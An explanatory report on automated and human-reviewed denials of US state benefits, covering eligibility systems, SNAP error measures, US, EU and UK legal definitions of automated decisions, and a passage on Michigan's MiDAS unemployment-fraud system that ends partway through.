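# Automated and human-reviewed denials of government benefits in US states

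## How a benefit claim is decided

State governments decide who receives Medicaid, food aid, cash aid for poor families and unemployment pay. Congress sets many of the rules and supplies much of the money, but claims go to a state office or, in some states, a county one. Staff there use an eligibility system, which is software that stores case data, applies the programme's rules and issues notices. An adverse action is a decision to deny, reduce, suspend or end a benefit. A wrongful denial is an adverse action against someone who met the programme's rules.

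Agencies refused eligible people long before they had computers. But while a caseworker who misreads a rule gets some cases wrong, the same misreading in an eligibility system can affect hundreds of thousands of people, according to Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025). The primer, from Georgetown University, draws on interviews with officials in seven states.

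### The four programmes

Medicaid pays for health care and long-term care for people with low incomes. The *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, counts 72.9 million people enrolled in July 2026, including those in the smaller Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). States run Medicaid, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees them. The federal government pays at least half the cost for most enrollees and 90% for the low-income adults whom the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added, according to KFF's *Medicaid 101*. EconoFact's *Understanding The Medicaid Program* (2026) puts Medicaid's total cost for 2024 at $919 billion, 65% of it federal.

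Anyone who meets Medicaid's eligibility rules has a right to coverage, but the rules differ between groups. For children, pregnant women, parents and most other adults under 65, the financial test is based only on income. People who qualify through age or disability often face a limit on savings as well. People who want home care, such as an aide to help with bathing and dressing, must also show that they need the help. From January 2027, the adults made eligible by the 2010 Affordable Care Act will also have to meet work and reporting requirements.

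The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives households money for groceries and is overseen by the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA). In April 2026 USDA (2026) announced that the agency responsible for SNAP would change its name from the Food and Nutrition Service to the Food and Nutrition Administration, so older documents use the earlier name. The federal government pays for all SNAP benefits and used to pay half of the states' administrative costs. A July 2025 law raised the states' share of those costs to 75%, starting in October 2026, as OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reported. Starting in October 2027, many states will also have to pay part of the benefits.

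Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) funds the monthly cash aid that Americans have long called welfare. States share a fixed federal grant of $16.4 billion a year and must add their own money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026). Federal law imposes work requirements and a five-year limit on federally funded aid, but it leaves income limits and benefit amounts to the states. In July 2023, the most a single parent with two children could receive was $204 a month in Arkansas and $1,243 in New Hampshire. Only 24% of TANF spending in fiscal 2024 went to this cash aid. The rest paid for things like job training and child care.

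Workers qualify for unemployment insurance based on their past earnings and the reason they lost their job, regardless of financial need. The U.S. Department of Labor oversees 53 programmes, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. State payroll taxes pay for the benefits and a federal payroll tax pays for administration (Congressional Research Service, *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation*, 2026). In fiscal 2025 about 5.4 million people started receiving benefits, which averaged $464 a week. States usually deny benefits to people who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. If the worker and the employer give different accounts of what happened, somebody has to weigh them.

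### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a parent of two loses a warehouse job and applies for SNAP and Medicaid. In 35 states, a single application covers at least three programmes, according to the non-profit Code for America. The parent can apply on the state's website, which may require an account and proof of identity, or take a paper form to a local office, where a caseworker can help.

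Online answers then go directly into the case record. Staff type in answers from paper forms, scan payslips and attach them to the right case. If someone attaches a payslip to the wrong case, the software will later treat it as missing. Some states also keep an index that gives each person one record across programmes. For SNAP, a caseworker also interviews the applicant, usually by phone.

The eligibility system next verifies the application by running a data match, which compares the claimant's record with another database. The Digital Government Hub lists sources that include Social Security and immigration records, a commercial wage database sold by the credit bureau Equifax, checks for benefits from a second state, and state records of deaths, court cases, imprisonment and lottery winnings. If the wages on file match the application, that may be enough to verify them. If they don't match,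 or if no database covers the question, the system or a caseworker sends a letter asking for proof by a deadline. A caseworker then reads any reply.

Once the facts are in the record, the rules engine, a part of the eligibility system, turns them into a result by applying fixed if-then rules. For example, if a household has three members and its countable income is above the limit for three, the result is "ineligible". Many such rules also determine countable income, including which earnings to include and which expenses to subtract. Some states use commercial software designed for this. Others still use mainframes programmed in COBOL, a language from around 1960, or spreadsheets that a program processes automatically. Someone has to update the rules each time the policy changes.

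The determination is the binding decision. The Digital Government Hub says that the rules engine makes an initial determination and a caseworker reviews it before making the final one. That seems to describe the usual design fairly, but it doesn't specify how much the caseworker examines, and states can complete some Medicaid decisions without a caseworker. Federal law reserves certain decisions for merit staff, who are public employees hired under a civil-service system.

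Agencies must also decide a SNAP application within 30 days, or within seven for households that qualify for expedited service, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The limit for Medicaid is 45 days unless the claim is based on disability. In April 2026, states decided 66% of income-based Medicaid and CHIP applications within a week and took longer than 45 days on 7%, according to CMS's *April 2026* (2026).

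The software then produces a notice, typically by filling in a template with the result and a stock sentence for each reason. A caseworker may add to the notice or may never see it. If the claim is approved, the system also starts the payments. If it is denied, the parent can appeal, and a hearing officer who took no part in the original decision hears both sides and can reverse it. Staff prepare the agency's case for the hearing. The software mostly logs the appeal request and, where the law requires it, continues benefits during the appeal.

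Approval lasts only until the next renewal, when the agency checks eligibility again. For Medicaid, the state must first try to renew coverage automatically using data it already has (an "ex parte" renewal). If that fails, it sends the enrollee a form. An enrollee who does not return the form can lose coverage through a procedural denial. Applicants and enrollees can both receive procedural denials, which are issued for a missed form, document, interview or deadline, without a finding that the person is ineligible.

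Most people who lose Medicaid at renewal lose it on procedural grounds. According to CMS, 5.8 million people were due for renewal in April 2026. States renewed 47% of them automatically and another 22% from a form. They ended coverage for 15% on procedural grounds and for 5% because they found the person ineligible. The remaining cases were still pending. The share of people who lost coverage on procedural grounds ranged from under 1% in some states to 46% in another. Some of these people had presumably found other insurance and saw no reason to reply. Others still qualified, but the federal figures do not separate the two groups.

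### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

A rules engine always gives the same result for the same data, and a programmer can trace that result to a particular rule. It makes no estimates. Benefit agencies now also use two other kinds of software, which work differently.

A statistical risk score is an estimate based on past claims, some of which turned out to be fraudulent or wrongly paid. Analysts fit a model that relates those outcomes to features of the claims. The model then gives each new claim a score, and the agency picks a threshold above which staff investigate or payment stops. A high score means that the claim resembles earlier fraudulent or wrongly paid ones, but it does not identify any rule the claimant has broken.

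Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text in response to a request. An agency might use one to summarise a case file or answer a caseworker's question about policy. The output can vary from one attempt to the next, and it can be wrong even when it reads well. The Digital Government Hub found that a state might be trying out generative AI while still running other functions on COBOL mainframes.

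Most of the known cases of mass wrongful denial in the states involve fixed rules. The line between fixed rules and statistical methods is not always clear, because a fixed formula can contain weights derived from a statistical study. Usually, though, either the rule or the data was wrong, and the software applied the rule to the data as programmed.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The Constitution limits how a state may take a benefit away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers on welfare challenged the ending of their payments without a prior hearing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Goldberg v. Kelly 397 U.S. 254 (1970)*, Justice William Brennan's majority opinion rejected the state's argument that welfare was a privilege and called the benefits "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them". That made them a form of property, which a state may not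 take without due process of law.

The U.S. Supreme Court therefore required states to hold a hearing before ending benefits. The recipient must get timely notice detailing the reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence and arguments in person to the decision-maker. The recipient may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial and give reasons for the decision.

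Six years later the court declined to extend this to every benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* decision (1976) concerned Social Security disability payments, and the justices held that the government could end those without a prior evidentiary hearing. They set out three factors for deciding how much process a situation calls for:

- the private interest at stake, such as a family's income
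- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Courts still use this test, which gives its factors no fixed weights. Much of the argument over automated decisions concerns the second factor, which requires a judge to consider how often the procedure goes wrong and how many of the errors an extra step, such as review by a caseworker, would catch. *Goldberg* still applies to aid based on need. The court treated disability insurance differently partly because its recipients need not be poor and partly because those cases depend largely on medical reports.

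Federal statutes and regulations set procedures for applying these principles. Medicaid and SNAP agencies must generally send written notice, with reasons, at least ten days before they cut or end a benefit, and a recipient who appeals promptly can usually keep the benefit until the hearing decision. Applicants have no benefit to keep, so their hearing comes after the denial. Federal law also requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. Federal protections are weaker for TANF because Congress specified in the 1996 act that it creates no individual entitlement, so protection depends more on state law.

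To contest a denial effectively, people need to be able to tell from the notice what went wrong. If the letter gives only "failure to provide information" as the reason, without naming the document, the claimant has very little to argue against at a hearing.

### Two kinds of error and how SNAP counts them

An agency can overpay someone or pay someone who does not qualify, and it can underpay or refuse someone who does. Stricter checks tend to reduce overpayment but increase refusals, so it matters a good deal which error the federal government measures and penalises.

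For SNAP, the better-known measure is the payment error rate, the share of benefit dollars that states paid in the wrong amount. State reviewers examine a sample of cases every month, and federal reviewers re-examine some of them. In June, USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) attribute 9.28 percentage points of that to overpayments and 1.33 to underpayments in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, an analysis for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the 2025 cuts. The rate does not measure fraud, and they report that most overpayments went to households that qualified for SNAP but received too much.

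Reviewers draw this sample only from households that receive benefits, so the payment error rate does not count people whom the state wrongly refused. For example, if 1,000 households qualify and the state wrongly turns away 100 of them but pays the other 900 correctly, its payment error rate is zero.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, tracks errors in denials, suspensions and terminations. A case counts as an error if the decision was inaccurate, the agency did not follow the required procedure, or the notice was late, unclear or wrong. The national rate was 44.5% in fiscal 2023, up from 23% in 2016, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

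The 44.5% includes refusals that failed only on notice, timing or procedure. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. That 17% is only a rough guide to the share of wrongful denials. If a household qualified but missed an interview, its refusal can count as correct as long as the agency followed its procedures. A household refused for a bad reason may also have been ineligible for a different reason.

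A state can have a low payment error rate and a high case and procedural error rate, or the reverse. Utah's payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 5.54%, among the lowest in the country, but its case and procedural error rate the year before was 67.15%, above the national rate of 43.81% in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) table. Massachusetts had a payment error rate of 12.49% and one of the lowest case and procedural error rates, 21.08%.

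From October 2027, only a state's payment error rate will determine what it owes towards SNAP benefits, and wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. A state with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. Above that, its share rises in steps to 15% for rates of 10% or more, although states with the very highest rates get a delay. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that, on 2025 figures, Utah would owe nothing and Massachusetts about $350 million a year.

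An agency therefore risks a costly error if it approves a doubtful case, but not if it refuses one. Bergh and Rosenbaum write that some states have already made SNAP harder for eligible families to get in order to lower their error rates. The number of people receiving SNAP has fallen by more than 4.5 million since the law passed, but the same law also narrowed who qualifies, so it is hard to establish how far the incentive has driven refusals.

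## How to tell whether a system informs a decision or makes it

The usual account of a benefit decision, in which the rules engine makes an initial determination and a caseworker reviews it, fits two very different offices. In one, the caseworker reads the payslips and sometimes disagrees with the software. In the other, the caseworker clicks "approve" on a list of results. To tell them apart, it helps to take a single case and ask five questions about it:

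- What happens if no person acts?
- Who or what changes the case status to "denied"?
- Does the reviewer see evidence beyond the system's output?
- Does the reviewer have the authority, time and knowledge to depart from that output?
- How often do reviewers depart from it?

A system makes the decision when software issues a binding determination and no person decides the case, which is called auto-adjudication. When a person does take part, the answer depends on whether that person could have reached a different result and whether people in that position ever do. The system informs the decision if the person weighs the evidence and has a real chance of going against the output. It still makes the decision if the denial would be issued anyway or if the person has no practical way to stop it. Many cases fall in between, and for those the agency's records are a better guide than its description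 of the process.

### Which records answer the questions

Every eligibility system has a default for cases that nobody has touched when time runs out. The case may wait in a queue, or the software may close it. The design documents and the schedule of overnight jobs should show which. Software does not always run as documented, so an auditor would also check a sample of denials for cases where no worker opened the file between the last change in the data and the notice. A worker can still approve a case that is waiting in a queue, though the delay harms a household without food money.

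The audit log should show who or what changed a case's status. It normally records the user account that made each change, the time, and the field's previous value. Overnight jobs tend to run under a system account, but account names are not conclusive. Software may attach the ID of the last worker on the case to a change that no worker made, and a worker may release several hundred denials by pressing one button. The times are harder to misread, because if 200 files closed in the same minute, nobody examined them. In Michigan, a log of which stages ran without human involvement helped to separate automatic findings of unemployment fraud from those that staff had handled.

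The screen largely determines what a reviewer sees. It may display the payslip, the employer's letter and the wage record with its dates, or only the words "income exceeds limit". In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for companies that use automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed factors for judging how much a tool had mattered, including whether the decision-maker "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output". In a benefit agency, the training guides, screen layouts and case notes would show which the reviewer saw. So would a log of the documents the reviewer opened, though it would not show whether the reviewer read them.

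Separate records are needed to show whether reviewers have the authority, time and knowledge to reject a system's output. User permissions show whether a reviewer can change a result and whether that requires a supervisor's approval. Staff instructions show whether the agency expects reviewers to use that power. Under Colorado's October draft, it was relevant whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Workload figures show how many minutes reviewers have for each case. Training records show whether reviewers know, for instance, how old the wage data in a database is likely to be. The effort of disagreeing also matters, because a busy reviewer will tend to accept the output if rejecting it requires a written justification and accepting it requires only a click.

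Override data record the system's result and the final decision in each case, so they show how often reviewers change the result. A low override rate is not good evidence that the software is accurate unless someone has also rechecked a sample of cases. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, and reviewers change 10 of them. An independent check later finds that 50 of the proposed denials were wrong, and that reviewers had changed only 8 of those. The agency could present its 1% override rate as a sign of accurate software, even though reviewers caught only 16% of the errors. Some disagreements will also be missing from the data, because a worker who distrusts a result may change the inputs until the rules engine gives the answer the worker thinks is right.

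The reviewer's own conclusion, written down before the system's output appears, would be better evidence. The Colorado Department of Law proposed to accept such a record as evidence that the output had not materially influenced the decision. Keeping such records would add work to every case, and few benefit agencies are likely to have them.

The notice is often the only record the claimant has, but it is the weakest evidence of who made the decision. A template can print a caseworker's name on a letter the caseworker never saw. Benefit notices must give the reason for a denial, which is different from explaining how the agency reached it. Colorado's August draft for companies went further. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a notice would have to describe the roles of the tool and any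 human reviewer. The October draft added that the notice must state whether the software denied the person automatically. A benefit claimant who wants this information will usually need the case file and probably the audit log.

### One applicant, five designs

A hypothetical mother of two applies for SNAP and reports wages of $2,100 a month from a bakery. The wage database shows $3,600 because it still includes $1,500 a month from a cleaning job she left seven weeks ago. Assuming an income limit of $3,000 for a household of three, she qualifies, so a denial would be wrongful. An agency could build its system to handle the mismatch in at least five ways, though a federal memo on automation in food aid may limit some of them.

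The simplest option is to show a caseworker both figures side by side, with the employers' names and the dates. The caseworker notices the cleaning job, phones the applicant, asks for a letter from the cleaning firm and approves the claim. If the caseworker does nothing, the application stays pending. The caseworker makes this decision, but the match still affects it, because nobody would otherwise have asked about the cleaning job. The display matters too, since a screen that showed only "income discrepancy: yes" would not show that one of the jobs had ended.

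Or the agency could use a risk score. Suppose a statistical model scores her application 82 out of 100 for the likelihood that the reported income is wrong, and every application above 70 goes to a specialist unit. The score is not a finding about her income, and a specialist decides whether she qualifies. But the software alone determines that she will face a closer check than a neighbour who scored 65. She may have to produce more documents than the neighbour, and each request adds a deadline she could miss. If the specialists can see the score and treat an 82 as a reason to doubt her, the model also influences the eligibility decision.

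In a system that drafts denials, the rules engine uses the higher wage figure, finds the person ineligible and puts a finished letter in a supervisor's queue. The letter goes out only after the supervisor signs it. The supervisor makes the decision if they can open the wage record, have time to follow it up, and do send some drafts back. Someone with 120 drafts to clear in a seven-hour day has three and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read the letter but not to phone an employer and wait for an answer. If the supervisor clears the queue every afternoon with an "approve all" button, the software is making the decision.

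In another version, a caseworker enters the data and cannot change the result. Who makes the decision then depends on what the caseworker may enter. If the manual requires the database figure whenever the two figures differ, whoever wrote that instruction decided the case in advance, and the software applied it. If the caseworker may instead judge which figure is right and enter $2,100, the caseworker makes the decision at data entry, before the rules engine runs. Either way, the audit log would probably show the caseworker's ID beside the result.

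Finally, the system may issue the denial overnight, without anyone opening the file. A scheduled job compares the two wage figures, takes the higher one, sets the status to "denied" and sends the letter to the printer. None of the officials who approved the rule considered whether this woman still had the cleaning job. They decided only how to treat mismatches in general, though an agency might argue that this makes the denial a human decision. If she appeals, the staff who prepare for the hearing may be the first people to look at her wages.

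### Why the answer varies within one system

Different people or programs may make the many smaller decisions in a claim. In the risk-score design, software chooses whom to check and a specialist decides who qualifies. Elsewhere, a caseworker may have wide discretion in an interview while a timer alone determines that a document is late. So the five questions work best when applied to one adverse action at a time and the finding that led to it. If a household lost food aid because of a late payslip, it makes little difference that a caseworker carefully worked out its rent.

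The same system can also make the decision in one case and only inform it in another. An agency may let software complete the simple claims and send the rest to staff. Even if staff review 90% of denials, applicants in the other 10% get no staff review. Review can also vary among the cases sent to staff, because a reviewer may study the file when the queue is short but not when it is long.

It also matters whether a system can deny benefits or only approve them. An automatic Medicaid renewal, for example, can extend coverage but not end it. An automatic approval may result in an overpayment, but not a wrongful denial. Saying that a state automates 60% of its decisions therefore means little without a breakdown by outcome. Reviewers' powers can also differ by outcome. A supervisor might be able to sign a denial alone but need a second signature to approve a claim despite a wage mismatch. An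 agency worried about its payment error rate would have a reason to require this.

Agencies and vendors often answer concerns about automation by saying there is a "human in the loop", an engineering term for a process in which a person takes part. The term applies regardless of what that person sees or may do. Four of the five designs have a human in the loop, including the locked result, where the caseworker can change nothing. Even a reviewer with the evidence and full authority may accept a wrong output, a problem called automation bias, which experiments on reviewers have tried to measure.

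### How legal definitions sort the five designs

The US budget office's memo, California's and Colorado's rules, and European and British law differ on when a system makes a decision rather than informs it. Their definitions do not bind state benefit agencies, but they are worth testing on the example because an agency or legislature that wanted its own definition would probably start from one of them.

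#### The federal memo

In memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). This category replaced two from the Biden administration, for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or otherwise significantly affects matters such as a person's civil rights (legal summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). These matters also include access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment (ML Strategies, 2025).

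"A principal basis" is a fairly demanding standard, but a drafted denial can meet it even if a supervisor signs the draft. The larger problem is that the memo covers only systems that use machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence". That probably excludes a rules engine that compares two wage figures and applies an income limit. If so, the memo's definition would not cover the most common form of overnight denial, even though no person takes part in it.

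#### California

California's privacy regulations apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Commenters wanted the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to put AI back into the definition, but the agency declined in its *FSOR Appendix B*, so systems that apply fixed rules count as well. The regulations took effect in January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. The duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

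A system substantially replaces a human decision when its output is used to make that decision "without human involvement", in wording quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025). A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they meet the three conditions that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists. They must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

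These conditions are similar to the questions about evidence, authority and knowledge. The locked result is an automated decision under them because the caseworker has no authority to change it. A drafted denial is also an automated decision if the supervisor merely signs it. None of the conditions expressly covers time or override rates, but it would be hard to argue that someone who approves drafts in bulk has done any analysis.

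An earlier version of the rules, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example where a business used the output as a key factor. That would have included a denial drafted by software, even if a conscientious supervisor reviewed it. The final rules omit this provision. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, and they do not cover decisions about public benefits.

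#### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly took the wider approach in May 2026. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, if the output "materially influences" that decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the statute) and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, classifying or recommending. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the act has no general exception for human review, so a company cannot avoid being covered by having someone check every output.

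In August, the Department of Law considered two readings of "de minimis". The stricter one covered only trifling or incidental factors, while the looser one also covered any factor that was not substantial. If a caseworker sees the wage match, then speaks to both employers and denies the claim mainly because of what they say, the match would probably count as a material influence under the stricter reading but might not under the looser one. The October draft drew on both lists of factors. It also presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker saw a score or recommendation and reached a decision consistent with it. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), that presumption would cover a tool that scores staff for promotion even if the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files.

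Under one of the two standards proposed in the August draft, a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker never viewed the output. That would have produced an odd result for the overnight denial, because nobody views the output of an overnight job. The department adopted final rules on 19 November. They include output used to make a decision without meaningful human involvement, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

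Some of the act's exclusions would matter for the bakery worker. It excludes databases and tools that only organise or present information for human review, so the side-by-side display is probably exempt. It also excludes routine routing of cases, which might exempt a score that the specialist never sees. Activities related to fraud-prevention technology are excluded too, and an agency could try to describe almost any wage match that way.

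The act covers decisions about public benefits, including eligibility and renewal. But according to Mondaq, the department's October cover letter says the act does not apply to state and local governments, though the letter encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. For companies, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a federal court order restricts enforcement for now, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The AI company xAI has sued. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

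#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that a human signature alone does not take a decision outside this rule, and that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it.

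The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how the score was produced and the agency would not have to.

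For the bakery worker, the ruling matters most for the risk score. If specialists refuse nearly everyone who scores above 80, a court following SCHUFA could treat the score as the decision, even though a specialist signs every refusal. If they examine each file and often approve high scorers, it would be much harder to say that they draw strongly on the score. The answer would depend on data showing how often specialists override the score. The score in SCHUFA passed from one company to another, so applying the ruling to a score produced and used within a single agency would extend it somewhat.

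The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics or behaviour. The act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers may make regulations about it. The act also permits more solely automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn of the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

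#### The definitions compared

The entries in the table are interpretations of the texts, not rulings. They show how each definition would apply to the bakery worker if that definition bound the agency and covered food aid. They are based on the assumption that the manual dictates which wage figure goes into the locked system, and they leave out Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention.

| Design | M-25-21 | California | Colorado | EU | UK |
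|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages shown side by side | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Risk score ranks the case | If staff rely mainly on the score | Not if staff properly review the file | Presumed, if staff see the score and the denial fits it | If staff draw strongly on the score | Not if staff involvement is meaningful |
| Denial drafted for sign-off | Only if AI produced it | Depends on the reviewer | Presumed | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |
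| Locked result | Only if the system is AI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Overnight denial | Only if the system is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These jurisdictions differ most clearly on the drafted denial. In California, the EU and the UK, an organisation can take the denial outside the definition by giving the supervisor the evidence, the time and the power to reject it. In Colorado, it would usually remain covered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected to the draft rules partly by arguing that the state's definitions are broader than those in California or the GDPR and would cover ordinary business activity. Colorado's definition does seem broader in the case of the drafted denial.

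Colorado's law is broader but imposes lighter duties. A company must give notice, explain an adverse outcome, let the person correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", offer a human review. California businesses must generally let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

The Colorado act's definition of that human review matches the five questions more closely than the other texts do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". But the review happens only after the denial, and only if the person asks for it.

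## Michigan's automatic findings of unemployment fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claimants' records with employers' wage reports, send out questionnaires, find people guilty of fraud and start collecting money from them. In many cases no employee made the finding. The agency later reversed most of the findings it reviewed.

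A fraud finding is harsher than an ordinary denial. In Michigan, it ended any active claim, cancelled the past wages the claim was based on, and added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. It also required more proof, because state law required the agency to determine both that it had overpaid the claimant and that the claimant had caused the overpayment through an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. A data match can provide evidence of an overpayment but not of the claimant's intent.

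The agency was short of money when it ordered MiDAS. Unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3% in the recession, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's University of Michigan case summary, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too punitive. A software company, FAST Enterprises, built MiDAS using rules the agency supplied.

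### From a wage match to a seized tax refund

Five former claimants sued over MiDAS in *Cahoo*. Judge David Lawson's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued in December 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. Staff could do any step by hand except generating the questionnaire, which the software always did.

MiDAS first cross-matched the wages that employers had reported for each Social Security number in a quarter with the benefits that person had received in the same quarter. If it found both, it flagged the case as potential fraud. Many honest people would meet that test, since someone who works in January and loses the job in February can have wages and benefits in the same quarter. An employer could also trigger a case by protesting that a former worker had quit. The system searched six years back, so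 many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming long before.

It then issued a questionnaire with two questions. One asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The other asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. Judge Alice Batchelder described what each answer led to in her partial dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

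| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Needed the money | Fraud |
| 2. Had not yet received the pay when reporting | Overpayment by mistake |
| 3. Reported net pay instead of gross | Overpayment by mistake |
| 4. Did not understand how to report | Overpayment by mistake |
| 5. Thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| 6. Someone else reported for me | Fraud |
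| 7. Someone else filed the claim for me | Fraud |
| 8. Other | Case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

Nearly anyone who has lost a job could truthfully choose the first answer. MiDAS treated that answer as proof of intent, even if the claimant had answered "no" to the question about false information. None of the eight options let people say they had qualified for the benefits.

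The form did not use the word "fraud", explain what had raised the agency's suspicion, or warn claimants that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency's older questionnaire had included that warning, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. CSG had recommended a clearer title and a statement of how much the claimant might owe, but the agency instead adopted a form with answers that software could easily process.

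Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email telling them to check their online account. Others got a letter at their last known address. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency left the old address in place and MiDAS kept using it.

The rules engine applied branching if-then rules that the agency called logic trees. Claimants had 10 days to answer a questionnaire online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded by default that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed a set of these cases and found that most of the automatic findings came from unreturned questionnaires. In those cases, the only evidence of intent was the unanswered form, and the agency often could not tell whether the claimant had seen it.

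MiDAS usually made its determinations at night. The case record showed who had moved a case through each stage and listed "batch" if the software had done it. According to the file of Kristen Mendyk, one of the five people who sued, the software issued the determination and closed the case within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency then sent three notices. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. Another stated that the claimant's actions indicated an intent to mislead, but gave no grounds. These two notices had the same title and form number, often had different case numbers, and did not refer to each other. The third listed the debt, which included the overpayment and a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Interest accrued at 1% a month. Batchelder calculated that a person who had received $400 four years earlier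 would owe $3,232.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that a person with good cause could appeal later, and many people learned of the debt only after the deadline. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letter unanswered, according to Batchelder. Some people appealed and won. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a claimant named Patterson who hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and the judge found no evidence of fraud.

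If nobody appealed, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant did not pay, it sent orders to intercept state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

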